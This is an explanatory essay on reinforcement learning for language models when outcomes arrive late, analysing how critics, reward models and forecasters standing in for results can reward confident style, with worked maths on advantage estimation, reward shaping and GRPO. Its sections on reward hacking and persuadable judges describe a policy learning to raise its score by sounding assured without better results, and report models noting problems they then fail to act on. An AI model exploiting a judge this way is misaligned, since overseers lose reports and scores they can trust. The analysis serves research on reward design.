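# Why value models trained on delayed outcomes can still be swayed by persuasive style

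## Why late outcomes usually bring in an intermediate judge

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, receives a score for how well the action went, and is trained toward whatever earned higher scores. Developers have applied the method to language models, which read and write text, since around 2022. At first the scores came from human ratings, and later many came from results, such as whether a maths answer was correct. But some results take months to arrive or cost too much to observe often. In those cases, training usually relies on a learned model or a person to predict the result. Confident, fluent writing may raise the prediction without improving the result, which would defeat part of the purpose of rewarding outcomes.

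### A plan that takes a year

Suppose a school district asks a language model for a plan to reduce pupil absence. The model writes a three-page plan, the district carries it out, and a year later somebody counts the absences.

Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard vocabulary for this case. The agent is the program that makes decisions, and each decision is an action, here the text of the plan. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, though the word can also mean the model being trained. A reward is a number given as feedback after an action. The return is the sum of rewards until the episode ends, usually with later rewards counting a little less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, with γ between 0 and 1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The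 school plan receives only one reward, the fall in absences.

Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later result. Suppose absences fall by a tenth after a school adopts a plan. The cause may have been the plan's home visits, the new bus timetable or a winter with little flu. We can't separate these causes using the final figure alone, and it takes many plans and many results for luck to average out.

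Human ratings avoid the wait for outcomes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes the early method, in which developers trained a reward model on people's preferences between answers and then trained the policy to score well on it. But a rater reading the three-page attendance plan has no absence figures, so they can see its assured tone and tidy structure but not its effect on absence. If raters favor the tone, training produces more of it, whether or not the plans work. A count of absences seems to fix this because it contains no opinion about the prose. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast for language models that act as judges. Such a judge reviews the same information the policy already had, and its biases can pass into the reward, whereas a resolved event provides new evidence.

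The raters had also been taking the place of a value function, which gives the expected return from a given point onward. In a passage quoted in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton wrote that training on human feedback "side-stepped the need for value functions by invoking human experts". Removing those experts hardly matters when results come back at once, but when results take a year, training needs some other estimate of what the plan is worth in the meantime.

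### Sparse, late in steps, late on the calendar

People use "delayed reward" for three different conditions, and only one of them creates this vacancy.

A reward is sparse when a long episode yields a single number. For example, a model may write a proof of 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and get only "right" or "wrong" as feedback. Pignatelli and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for problems where actions hardly affect the outcome except in a few rare cases, and they complain that the literature often confuses sparse rewards with delayed ones. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023), for example, describes feedback in sparse-reward tasks as "delayed or even absent" and treats both as one problem of long-term credit.

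A reward is late in steps when many actions lie between the decision that mattered and the result. Zhang cites a software-repair set-up where agents (models that work through tools over many turns) averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If the repair fails, the reward penalizes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and dozens of sensible later ones equally. The tests at the end can still run within minutes, so the real result is available for every attempt.

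The attendance plan is the reverse case. It has hardly any steps, since the model writes one document and stops, but the attendance figure isn't available for a year. A result that is expensive to obtain has the same effect as a delayed one, as with a research proposal that takes weeks of computing to carry out.

Rewards that are sparse or arrive many steps late make learning slow and noisy, but developers can handle both problems without a judge by sampling several attempts at the same task and comparing their final rewards. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no critic (a learned model that predicts the outcome along the way) and reports the best average success rates among the methods it compares on two agent benchmarks. Training doesn't require a critic, but leaving it out loses some accuracy. In *FOCUS*, Jiang, Jurayj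 and colleagues (2026) trained a critic alongside a search agent and reached 55.4% accuracy on a deep-search benchmark, compared with 48.2% for the strongest alternative.

### What waiting costs

When outcomes arrive late, developers have to wait for each real result, but sometimes they can accept the delay instead of using an intermediate judge.

Training the plan writer directly on outcomes is mostly impractical, because each round of training normally uses fresh output from the current version of the model. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting model trained over 200 rounds, with eight attempts at every question. If each round had to wait a year for a plan's results, the same schedule would take the plan writer 200 years, and trying eight plans under the same conditions would require eight identical copies of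 each school district.

Spotify faced a milder version of this problem. It wanted to recommend new podcasts according to how much people would listen over the following 60 days. Waiting for the full figure would leave it with no data on a new release, while short-term signals arrived quickly but matched the goal poorly. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's solution, a statistical model built from the complete listening histories of older shows. The model revises its estimate of a new show's 60-day figure as each day's listening comes in. Spotify could have waited for the real outcomes, but this intermediate judge worked better than either waiting or using the short-term signals, and the company now uses it in production.

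That judge works mainly from what listeners did after the recommendation. The school district has equivalent evidence in its weekly absence figures, which start arriving in the first month. A judge that uses those figures has much better evidence than one that reads only the plan, though how much better depends on how well the early figures predict the late ones. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the guarantee for their method reduces to the ordinary one for delayed feedback when the early signals carry no information. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (2018) found that, with a suitable intermediate signal, the delay adds to the losses during learning instead of multiplying them, as it does under a naive approach.

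### Fast simulators

A simulator shortens the wait for delayed outcomes. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) presents one called SMB Bench, in which a model runs a wholesaler's produce buying desk for 90 simulated days. The consequences are slow by design. A restaurant that receives a short delivery orders less over the following weeks, and demand lost to empty shelves is hidden because the sales log doesn't record shoppers who leave with nothing. The simulator computes profit once, after the last day.

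Training on 90-day profit needed no critic. The researchers restored a recorded run at a morning between day 60 and day 85 and had the policy continue from there four times. A continuation earned 1 if it ended with more profit than the recorded run, and 0 otherwise. They had earlier tried a shortcut, scoring single decisions about restocking onions against a local measure, but 90-day profit fell as the score rose in training. The measure left out delivery minimums, the ageing of stock and the cash that all products share.

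Bansal and colleagues also measured how well existing models handle delayed consequences. Sixteen models played 859 scored quarters, and only three earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. GPT-6 Astra made $7,749 a quarter, Gemini 4 Carbon $7,703 and Claude Fable 5.2 $7,275. The rule made $6,412, and a scripted expert made $10,795.

A closer audit of nine of the models found that they often wrote down a problem without acting on it. In 136 cases a model had noted its own forecast of demand, and in 107 of them (78.7%) it then stocked less than 60% of that amount. In 323 quarters, short deliveries drove customers' orders down. The models connected the two in writing in 21.4% of those quarters, and in only 3.7% did they also extend protection against shortfalls to all customers within three mornings of the note. The setting is one simulated trade, and the researchers selected tasks in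 which the delayed effect is costly, so the percentages may not carry over to other work. But they are a problem for any judge that reads text, because a notebook with the right diagnosis makes a good impression, and here it was a poor guide to the next purchase.

Training on final profit changed the model's behaviour more than its written reasoning. On a business it had not seen before, the share of cases in which the model identified the effect of empty shelves in its reasoning rose only from 84.7% to 85.6%. Reversals of customer protection fell from 5.8 to 1.0 a quarter. Profit rose by $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so the true gain may be zero.

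A programmer can write down the rules for stock, spoilage and cash, but nobody has equally good rules for how three pages of advice change the mornings of several thousand families. A simulator of the school district would have to include somebody's guess about whether the plan works, and that guess would serve as the intermediate judge.

### Replaying the past

A developer can learn from past results without waiting, because they are already known. How much the developer can learn depends on whether the archive records actions or events.

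An archive might hold 5,000 old attendance plans with the absence figures that followed. The standard way to estimate how well a new policy π would do, using data from an old policy μ, is to weight each recorded result by π(a|x)/μ(a|x), the new policy's probability of writing plan a in situation x divided by the old policy's. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the log gives a reward only where the new choice matches the one actually made. A new three-page plan will almost never match an archived one exactly.

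Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, call the missing condition overlap and consider it often implausible for text. Their workaround sorts old texts into a few broad strategies and learns which strategy suits which situation. The old system then writes drafts until one fits the chosen strategy. This improved on the old system in their experiments, but it can only deliver texts the old system could have written. According to *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025), the typical approach is to train a reward predictor on the log and use its predictions to improve the policy. The predictor is again an intermediate judge, and accurate predictions are hard to get once the new policy has moved away from the old one.

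Archives of events work much better. Future-as-Label (Turtel et al.) trains a model to forecast news events whose results are already on record.

1. Freeze a news archive at a date t and generate a yes-or-no question about something due to resolve later. The follow-up study on scoring rules gives an example: will the Trump administration announce a suspension or end of the 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026? The cutoff is January 15.
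2. Have a separate, frozen language model, the resolver, read articles from after t and record the outcome y as 1 or 0. It never receives the forecasts.
3. Give the policy the question and only those articles that date from t or before. The events postdate its original training data, so it cannot recall the answer.
4. Sample four chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability p.
5. Score each with y·log(p) + (1 − y)·log(1 − p).
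6. Subtract the average score of the four, and make the chains that beat it more likely.

Suppose the event happened and the four forecasts were 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. Their scores are −0.11, −0.36, −0.69 and −1.61, with an average of −0.69. Relative to that average, the first two chains gain 0.59 and 0.33, the third stays about level and the last loses 0.92. If an event has a true chance q, the expected score is highest at p = q, so overstatement lowers the score on average. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules. The score depends only on p and y, so eloquent reasoning can't change it without changing the forecast probability.

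Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 such questions. They tested it on 500 later ones and on 293 questions people had written for Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The Brier score below is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened, and lower is better for both measures.

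| Model | Metaculus, Brier | Metaculus, calibration error | Generated questions, Brier | Generated questions, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

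The untrained model was barely better than a permanent 50%. After training it beat a model seven times its size.

Later work has extended the method. In the scoring-rule study, Turtel and colleagues tried five rules using 8,041 questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days, and all five improved the Brier score. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the model search a dated archive at several dates before each event resolved. The model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another, on a scale that runs up to 2 because each question has several possible answers. The paper's proof that the reward favours accurate forecasts assumes that nothing in the archive reveals the result.

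All of this depends on the tariff decision being the same whatever the model answered, so one recorded result can be used to grade any number of forecasts. An attendance plan, however, affects the absences used to judge it. If Y(a) is the outcome that follows answer a, then Y(a) is the same for every a when the answers forecast a past event. When the answers are plans, Y(a) varies with a, and the archive records it only for the plan that a district actually followed.

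Forecasting live events adds an incentive problem. Proper scoring rules favour truthful forecasts assuming the forecaster cannot influence the event, an assumption McCarthy stated in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when the forecaster can influence the event, the best-scoring forecast generally differs from what the forecaster believes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that the rules can even reward manipulating the event. Archived events avoid this problem because forecasts can no longer influence them.

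### Three judges

Replay produces a capable forecaster, and a developer could give it the attendance plan and ask how likely absences are to fall. The forecaster would then be acting as a judge, on material unlike its training questions. It learned from news reports, but the plan was written by a policy that gets more reward when the forecast is high.

The forecaster is one of three judges that can stand in for an outcome that is a year away, and each enters training at a different point. A learned critic, also called a value model, predicts the eventual outcome from what has happened so far, and training uses the prediction to work out which actions went better than expected. A reward model produces a score that training treats as the reward, so the absence count may never enter the update. A forecaster, whether a person or a language model, rates the plan by predicting how it will turn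 out, and the policy learns from that rating.

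## Three ways a learned value estimate enters training

A critic that overrates confident writing may or may not push the policy toward it, depending on how training uses the critic's estimate. Training can subtract the estimate from the real result, substitute it for a result that hasn't arrived, or use it as the reward.

The same example applies to all three ways. A model is halfway through writing an attendance plan that has a 0.5 chance of success, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. It then writes, "This approach will work in every school." The sentence doesn't change what the schools will do, so the chance stays at 0.5, and an accurate method would give the sentence no credit. But the critic associates such sentences with success, perhaps because confident plans did better in its training data, and its estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

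### Subtracting the estimate from the real result

Write s for everything in the text so far, a for the next piece of text and R for the final result. Policy gradient methods, the usual family for training language models on rewards, move the policy's parameters along

∇log π(a|s) · (R − b(s))

The first factor is the direction that increases the probability of a. The second estimates the advantage, which is how much better things went than expected. The update makes a more likely when this estimate is positive and less likely when it is negative. The baseline b(s) is the result expected before a is chosen, and the critic is most commonly used to supply it.

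A baseline that depends only on s leaves the average update unchanged, however wrong it is:

E[∇log π(a|s) · b(s)] = b(s) · Σₐ π(a|s) · ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s)

= b(s) · ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible next pieces of text add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the slope of their sum is zero. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) prove a slightly more general version in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, where the baseline can be any function of the states and actions before a.

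In the example, the critic's estimate just before the confident sentence is 0.5. The average result is also 0.5, so the sentence correctly gets an expected advantage of zero. The text after it has a baseline of 0.8, so its advantage averages −0.3. That offset is the same for everything the policy might write next, so it doesn't favour any continuation, but it does add noise. Since R is either 0 or 1, the average square of R − b rises from 0.25 to 0.34, and training needs more samples to reach the same precision.

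This protection requires the critic to make its estimate before it trains on the sample. Schulman and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the critic first fits the new data perfectly, so every difference is zero and the policy learns nothing. The proof also covers only the plain gradient. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm that pairs a language model with a critic, limits how far each update can go, which makes the cancellation only approximate. Most importantly, R has to be the real result.

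### Standing in for the part not yet seen

One result for a text of several thousand tokens is a very noisy guide to any single sentence. A critic can give faster feedback by comparing its estimates before and after the sentence. The comparison is the temporal-difference error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here V is the critic's estimate, rₜ is any reward at step t, and γ is the discount, which developers of language models commonly set to 1. Using V(sₜ₊₁) in place of the rewards still to come is called bootstrapping. For the confident sentence, δ is 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The baseline proof doesn't apply to V(sₜ₊₁), because V(sₜ₊₁) depends on the sentence.

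Schulman and colleagues combine the errors from successive steps into what they call generalized advantage estimation:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later errors get. At λ = 0 only the first error counts, so the update relies entirely on the critic's next estimate. At λ = 1 the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving R − V(sₜ), the real result minus a baseline.

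Now treat the confident sentence as one step, and suppose the outcome arrives k steps later with the critic still at 0.8. The sentence earns an error of +0.3. The steps in between earn nothing, since the estimate doesn't move. When the outcome arrives, the error is R − 0.8, which averages −0.3, but by then its weight is λᵏ. The sentence's expected advantage is therefore

0.3 − 0.3λᵏ = 0.3(1 − λᵏ)

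| λ | Outcome 1 step later | 50 steps later | 1,000 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.015 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A λ of 0.95 is a common default, and 50 tokens is only two or three sentences. So under ordinary settings, a critic swayed by style can pass nearly its whole error on to the policy, even though every text eventually gets a real outcome. More samples don't reduce this error, because it is a bias in the average. An early correction does reduce it. If the critic's estimate drops back to 0.5 ten steps later, when it processes the plan's budget, then k is 10, however long the outcome takes.

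### What critics of long reasoning got wrong

This matters only if critics are wrong about individual steps, and in 2024 they often were. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition maths with PPO. To check the critic, they found the true value of each half-finished solution by having the policy complete it 256 times and counting the correct answers. The critic came within 0.05 of that value for at most 65% of steps. For most of the training, it was little better than chance at picking which of five sampled next steps had the highest true value. Its errors also grew as solutions went on, which the researchers attribute to early steps looking more like the training data.

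The usual diagnostic revealed none of this, since the critic explained 70–90% of the variance in results, which normally indicates that a critic is well trained. But a critic can reach that level by telling easy problems from hard ones, whereas bootstrapping uses the difference between two neighbouring estimates for the same problem, one step apart.

Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with the average result of nine fresh completions from each point. Each round of training took up to five times as long, but the method matched PPO's best accuracy in a third to two thirds of the total time PPO needed. It works because a program can restart a text anywhere and check a maths answer immediately, whereas no program can immediately check an attendance plan.

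A few months later, *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reported that a critic's bias toward an irrelevant feature had carried over to the policy. The ByteDance team trained a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The reward came from a rule-based check of the final answer, regardless of length. Even so, the model's answers became much shorter soon after training began, and its accuracy fell.

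The cause was the critic's starting point. Developers often start a critic as a copy of a reward model, which has learned to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The estimate therefore drifts upward as an answer grows, giving successive tokens positive temporal-difference errors. More of these errors count toward early tokens than late ones, so the policy learns to favour what comes early, and its answers become short. The same mechanism applies to the confident sentence, where it affects tone instead of length. A drift toward assured phrasing would be harder to notice than a change in length, which anyone can measure by counting tokens.

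Yuan and colleagues made two fixes. Before training the policy, they used it to generate answers and fitted the critic to the actual results. During training, they used λ = 1 for the critic, so that it learned from full results, and a lower λ for the policy. With both changes, accuracy on AIME problems rose from 5.6% to 41.9%.

They also varied the policy's λ while keeping the critic's at 1:

| Policy's λ | AIME accuracy |
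|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.0 | 29.4% |

Setting λ to 1 would have kept out the critic's bias completely, but that setting scored 12.5 points lower than 0.99. Developers therefore have a good practical reason to let the critic's estimates influence the update. The paper's argument that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient holds only for the estimate subtracted as a baseline. When λ is below 1, the paper's formula also includes the critic's estimates for later steps, which add bias when they are wrong, according to Schulman and colleagues' analysis.

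*VAPO*, the follow-up by Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), raised the score on the 2024 examination to 60, against 5 for ordinary PPO. It reached only 11 without the early fitting of the critic to real results. The method also sets the policy's λ by the length l of the answer, as 1 − 1/(0.05l). For a 10,000-token answer, λ is 0.998, and the weight on later errors falls to about a third after 500 tokens. A sentence that the critic overrated 5,000 tokens before the end would therefore keep almost all of its undeserved credit. The longer window helps with the last part of an answer, but before that the policy depends on the critic being accurate. In these experiments, the critic stayed close to accurate because it was trained on a steady supply of maths answers that could be checked immediately.

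### When the update comes before the outcome

The attendance plan has no such stream. Suppose the model writes the plan on Monday and the developer updates the policy that night. The sum of temporal-difference errors then has to end before R is known, so the critic's latest estimate usually takes R's place. At λ = 1 the sum is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The same holds at any other λ, because the later error that would have cancelled the 0.3 is never computed. Schulman and colleagues showed that λ = 1 is unbiased however inaccurate the critic is, but their result applies only when the sum runs to the real return.

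A short wait can still reduce the premium. If six weeks of absence figures lower the estimate from 0.8 to 0.6, an update then with λ = 1 credits the sentence with 0.1 instead of 0.3. The remaining premium is the critic's error at the cut-off.

Using the score as the reward removes even this partial correction. If a reward model scores the finished plan 0.8 instead of 0.5, training treats 0.8 as the result. The premium is 0.3 for every λ and any delay. If training also uses a critic, it learns to predict the reward model's score, so making the critic more accurate only helps the policy raise that score more efficiently.

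A method from Meta shows how close the two roles can be. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) starts from the usual reward model, trained on preferences between answers. That training optimizes only the score at the last token, so scores at earlier tokens are mostly noise. When given only the first half of each answer, a standard reward model built on Qwen3 8B picked the preferred answer 52.0% of the time.

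Nikulkov's temporally coherent reward modeling adds two penalties to training. One pulls every intermediate score toward the final score, and the other toward the score at the next token. These penalties have the same form as the two standard ways of training a critic, on full returns and on bootstrapped ones. Accuracy on half-answers rose to 74.3% for the 8B model. For a 32B model, it rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on complete answers stayed at about 93.5%.

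Both penalties use the model's own final score as their target. Nikulkov would prefer to predict the true reward, but preference data doesn't contain it. The intermediate scores therefore predict the final score, and they change with phrasing wherever the final score does. When the prompt asked for the capital of Italy, "Rome" scored highest of the answers he tried. With "It is Rome", the score dipped during the first words and recovered at "Rome". This model scored directness higher, but one trained on other preferences could just as easily favour confidence. Nikulkov's tests also found that the intermediate scores only approximate the expected final score.

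The model's training data makes a large difference. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a maths solution, a version trained on general preferences scored 23.7 out of 100. A version trained on maths solutions, with labels only for whether the final answer was right, scored 44.9. Because the second version was also trained on the subject being tested, its higher score can't be attributed to outcome labels alone. A much larger model trained on labels for every step scored 78.3.

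Nikulkov then used one frozen copy as both reward model and critic in PPO. This cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, and a separate reward model gave comparable scores. The runs used λ = 1, so the critic served only as a baseline, and its mistakes could add noise but not change the average update. But the same copy also supplied the reward, so its mistakes became part of the objective the policy was trained on.

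### Potential-based shaping

There is a way to reward a policy for pleasing an unreliable judge without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when extra rewards are safe in this sense. Let Φ(s) be any score for a situation s, which they call a potential. On each move from s to s′, add the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

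to the real reward. Each potential enters once with a plus sign and once, a step later, with a minus sign. Over an episode of T steps nearly everything cancels, and as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes it, the new return is

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The starting situation s₀ doesn't depend on the policy, so the last term is the same for every policy. If the potential at the end is zero, the middle term disappears and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

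With the persuadable judge as the potential and γ = 1, a plan with the confident sentence gets a bonus of 0.3. At the end, the potential drops from 0.8 to 0, which subtracts 0.8. A plain plan gets no bonus and loses 0.5 at the end. Both plans total −0.5, so only the real results can make one score higher than the other.

The judge may be as wrong as it likes, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds even if the potential changes during training. But three other conditions matter:

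- The bonus has to be a difference of potentials. Ng and colleagues showed that any other bonus for moving between situations can make a worse policy look best, unless one knows more about the environment. Paying the judge's score at every step, with nothing taken back, doesn't qualify.
- Episodes have to end at a potential of zero. The alternative is an endless task with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, where the final term fades away.
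- The real reward has to be in the return, and the learner has to discount it and the bonuses at the same rate γ.

Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that keep a running estimate of each action's value, shaping produces the same updates as starting those estimates at different numbers. A wrong judge therefore has the same effect as wrong starting estimates. They can send the learner exploring in a bad direction for a while, but real results eventually overwrite them.

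Schulman and colleagues show that generalized advantage estimation is also a form of shaping, with the critic as the potential and the shaped rewards discounted by an extra factor of λ. This extra factor means the discounts no longer match. The confident sentence gets its full 0.3, while the offsetting deduction k steps later shrinks to 0.3λᵏ.

Calendar delay does more damage because training treats the episode as over before the real reward comes in. If the developer leaves the potential at 0.8 when the plan is finished, the final term stays in the return. That term isn't the same for every policy because, as *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out, an agent's actions affect where it ends up. Here they affect how assured the finished plan sounds. If the developer instead sets the final potential to zero, as the theorem requires, every plan totals −0.5 until the absence figures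 arrive, so there is nothing to learn from. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes the same problem in tasks that reward only reaching a goal, where all attempts that miss it have equal returns.

So a judge used this way is safe only once the outcome is available to correct its estimate. The developer could keep the plan on file and make the correction a year later, but by then the policy would have gone through many more rounds of training.

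### Training without a critic

Many developers avoid critics altogether. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the best-known way to do so, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, each answer gets a score, and the group's average serves as the baseline. The advantage of answer i is

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

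and every token in the answer receives it. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right ones get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. There is no second large model to hold in memory, and no intermediate estimate for a confident sentence to raise. The price is coarse credit, since a brilliant step and a pointless one in the same answer count equally. And if all the answers are right or all are wrong, then every advantage is zero, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, and the group teaches nothing.

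GRPO removes the critic but still needs a score for every answer. When a program can check the answer, the score is a real result. In *DeepSeekMath*, the scores came from a learned reward model trained on rule-based judgments of correctness. For attendance plans, the developer has to either wait for the absence figures or use a judge that scores the plans right away. If the developer uses a judge, GRPO is another way of using the judge's score as the reward.

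Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify a judge's slight bias toward confident writing. Suppose four plans are equally likely to succeed, but a judge scores the two confident ones at 0.8 and the two plain ones at 0.5. The confident plans get an advantage of +1 and the plain ones −1. A much less biased judge that scored them at 0.53 and 0.50 would produce the same advantages, because the division rescales the differences. Real differences in quality would dilute the effect. But where the plans are about equally good, a very slight bias toward confidence is enough to determine which ones the policy learns from.

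*DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step of the reasoning with a process reward model. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones. An inflated score for one step therefore raises the advantage of every token in that step and the steps before it. Shaping would subtract the inflated score in a later term, but this method does not. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that process reward models are often the better choice for picking among finished answers or guiding a search. Their benefit is less clear for training a policy, where rewards based on the final result can outperform them and the step scores may lead to severe reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing better work.

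## How confident style gains value in a model trained on results

In the attendance example, one confident sentence raised the critic's estimate from 0.5 to 0.8. A critic can learn to respond this way when trained only on absence figures, with no human ratings of plans.

In a hypothetical archive of 1,000 old plans, half succeeded. People who plan well often write well too, so 80% of the successful plans sound confident, compared with 40% of the failed plans.

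| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 400 | 200 | 0.67 |
| Hesitant | 100 | 300 | 0.25 |

A judge that uses only style, fitted to these results, scores confident plans 0.67 and hesitant ones 0.25. Both scores are correct for the archive. The judge's Brier score is 0.21, against 0.25 for one that always answers 0.5, so fitting to results favours using style. But rewriting a hesitant plan in a confident tone would raise its score by 0.42 without changing any measure in it or what the schools do. The judge is a persuadable proxy, a stand-in for the outcome whose score rises with presentation even when the outcome doesn't improve.

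The score is a good estimate of how often plans that sound like this one succeeded. Training uses the score as if it measured how much sounding this way helps a plan succeed, but the archive contains no information about that effect.

A judge that also examines the substance relies less on style, but the examination has to be very good before style stops mattering. Suppose the judge can test each plan's substance, and the test is right with the same probability whatever the tone. By Bayes' rule, a confident tone doubles the odds of success (0.8/0.4) and a hesitant one divides them by three (0.2/0.6). Passing a test of accuracy a multiplies the odds by a/(1 − a). Plans that pass then get these scores:

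| Accuracy of the test | Confident plan | Hesitant plan | Gain from rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.995 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

A test that is right 70% of the time would be respectable for a plan whose results are a year away, but it removes hardly any of the gain from confident style. Tone is easy to judge from a few sentences, but whether home visits will bring pupils back in a particular town depends partly on facts that aren't in the plan, so closer reading can't make the test 99% accurate.

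### Approval and results

A reward model trained on human approval can learn the same correlation, since raters have also seen that good plans tend to be well written. But style gains additional weight in such a model because it also persuades the raters. Liu and colleagues cite work by Wen and others in which training on human feedback made models more persuasive, and evaluators accepted wrong answers more often.

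When tone and success are unrelated, a judge fitted to results and a judge fitted to approval can score plans differently. Suppose half of all plans succeed, and 60% of both the successful and the failed plans sound confident. A judge fitted to enough results will score both styles at 0.5. A judge fitted to approval will still score confident plans higher if raters prefer them, and more ratings will only measure that preference more precisely. Outcome grounding, which means fitting a judge to real results or checking it against them, therefore removes the influence of raters' taste but keeps any link between tone and success in the data.

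### What the judge inherits from pretraining

Removing a bias the judge already had also takes a fair number of results. Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, as Liu and colleagues describe, by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. The judge therefore starts with the internal features the language model used to predict text. These very likely include tone, since a model has to track tone to continue a confident paragraph in a confident voice. Fitting a weight to an existing feature takes far less data than learning what makes families send their children to school.

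When outcomes arrive late, there are few results to train on, and a small dataset is bad at correcting a preference the value model has inherited. If a dataset contains 20 finished plans, ten confident and ten hesitant, each with an even chance of success, the two groups will differ by at least two successes, or 20 percentage points, about half the time by luck alone. The developer can't distinguish a real effect of that size from none, and a value model that started out favoring confident writing may well continue to do so. Even with plentiful results, the ByteDance team's critic inherited a bias from a reward model and passed it on to the policy.

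*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related risk when one language model supplies the training data for another. If the policy and the reward model had similar pretraining, they share gaps in knowledge, and the reward model may reinforce a plausible mistake that neither can detect. The survey lists confident phrasing among the biases a policy could exploit, along with long reasoning and particular formatting. It argues that shared pretraining creates this risk but reports no experiment that isolates the effect.

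### When a stand-in for the outcome is valid

Statisticians have worked on delayed outcomes for decades. A cancer trial may measure tumour size as a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome, because survival takes years to observe. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into one prediction and sets out when that prediction can replace the outcome.

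Their method joins two data sets. An experiment records who received a treatment W and the surrogates S that followed, but it has no figures for the late outcome Y. An older data set records S and Y but not W. Both include background facts X, such as age or schooling. The surrogate index is the expected outcome given the surrogates and the background, estimated from the older data:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

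This is a value model in all but name. The treatment's average effect on the index equals its average effect on the real outcome if three conditions hold:

- Among people with the same background, who receives the treatment has nothing to do with how they would have fared (unconfoundedness).
- Among people with the same surrogates and background, the treated and the untreated have the same distribution of outcomes (surrogacy).
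- People with the same surrogates and background have the same distribution of outcomes in both data sets (comparability).

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes surrogacy and comparability as two forms of invariance. Surrogacy requires the relationship between early and late results to be the same with and without the treatment, and comparability requires it to be the same in old experiments as in the new one.

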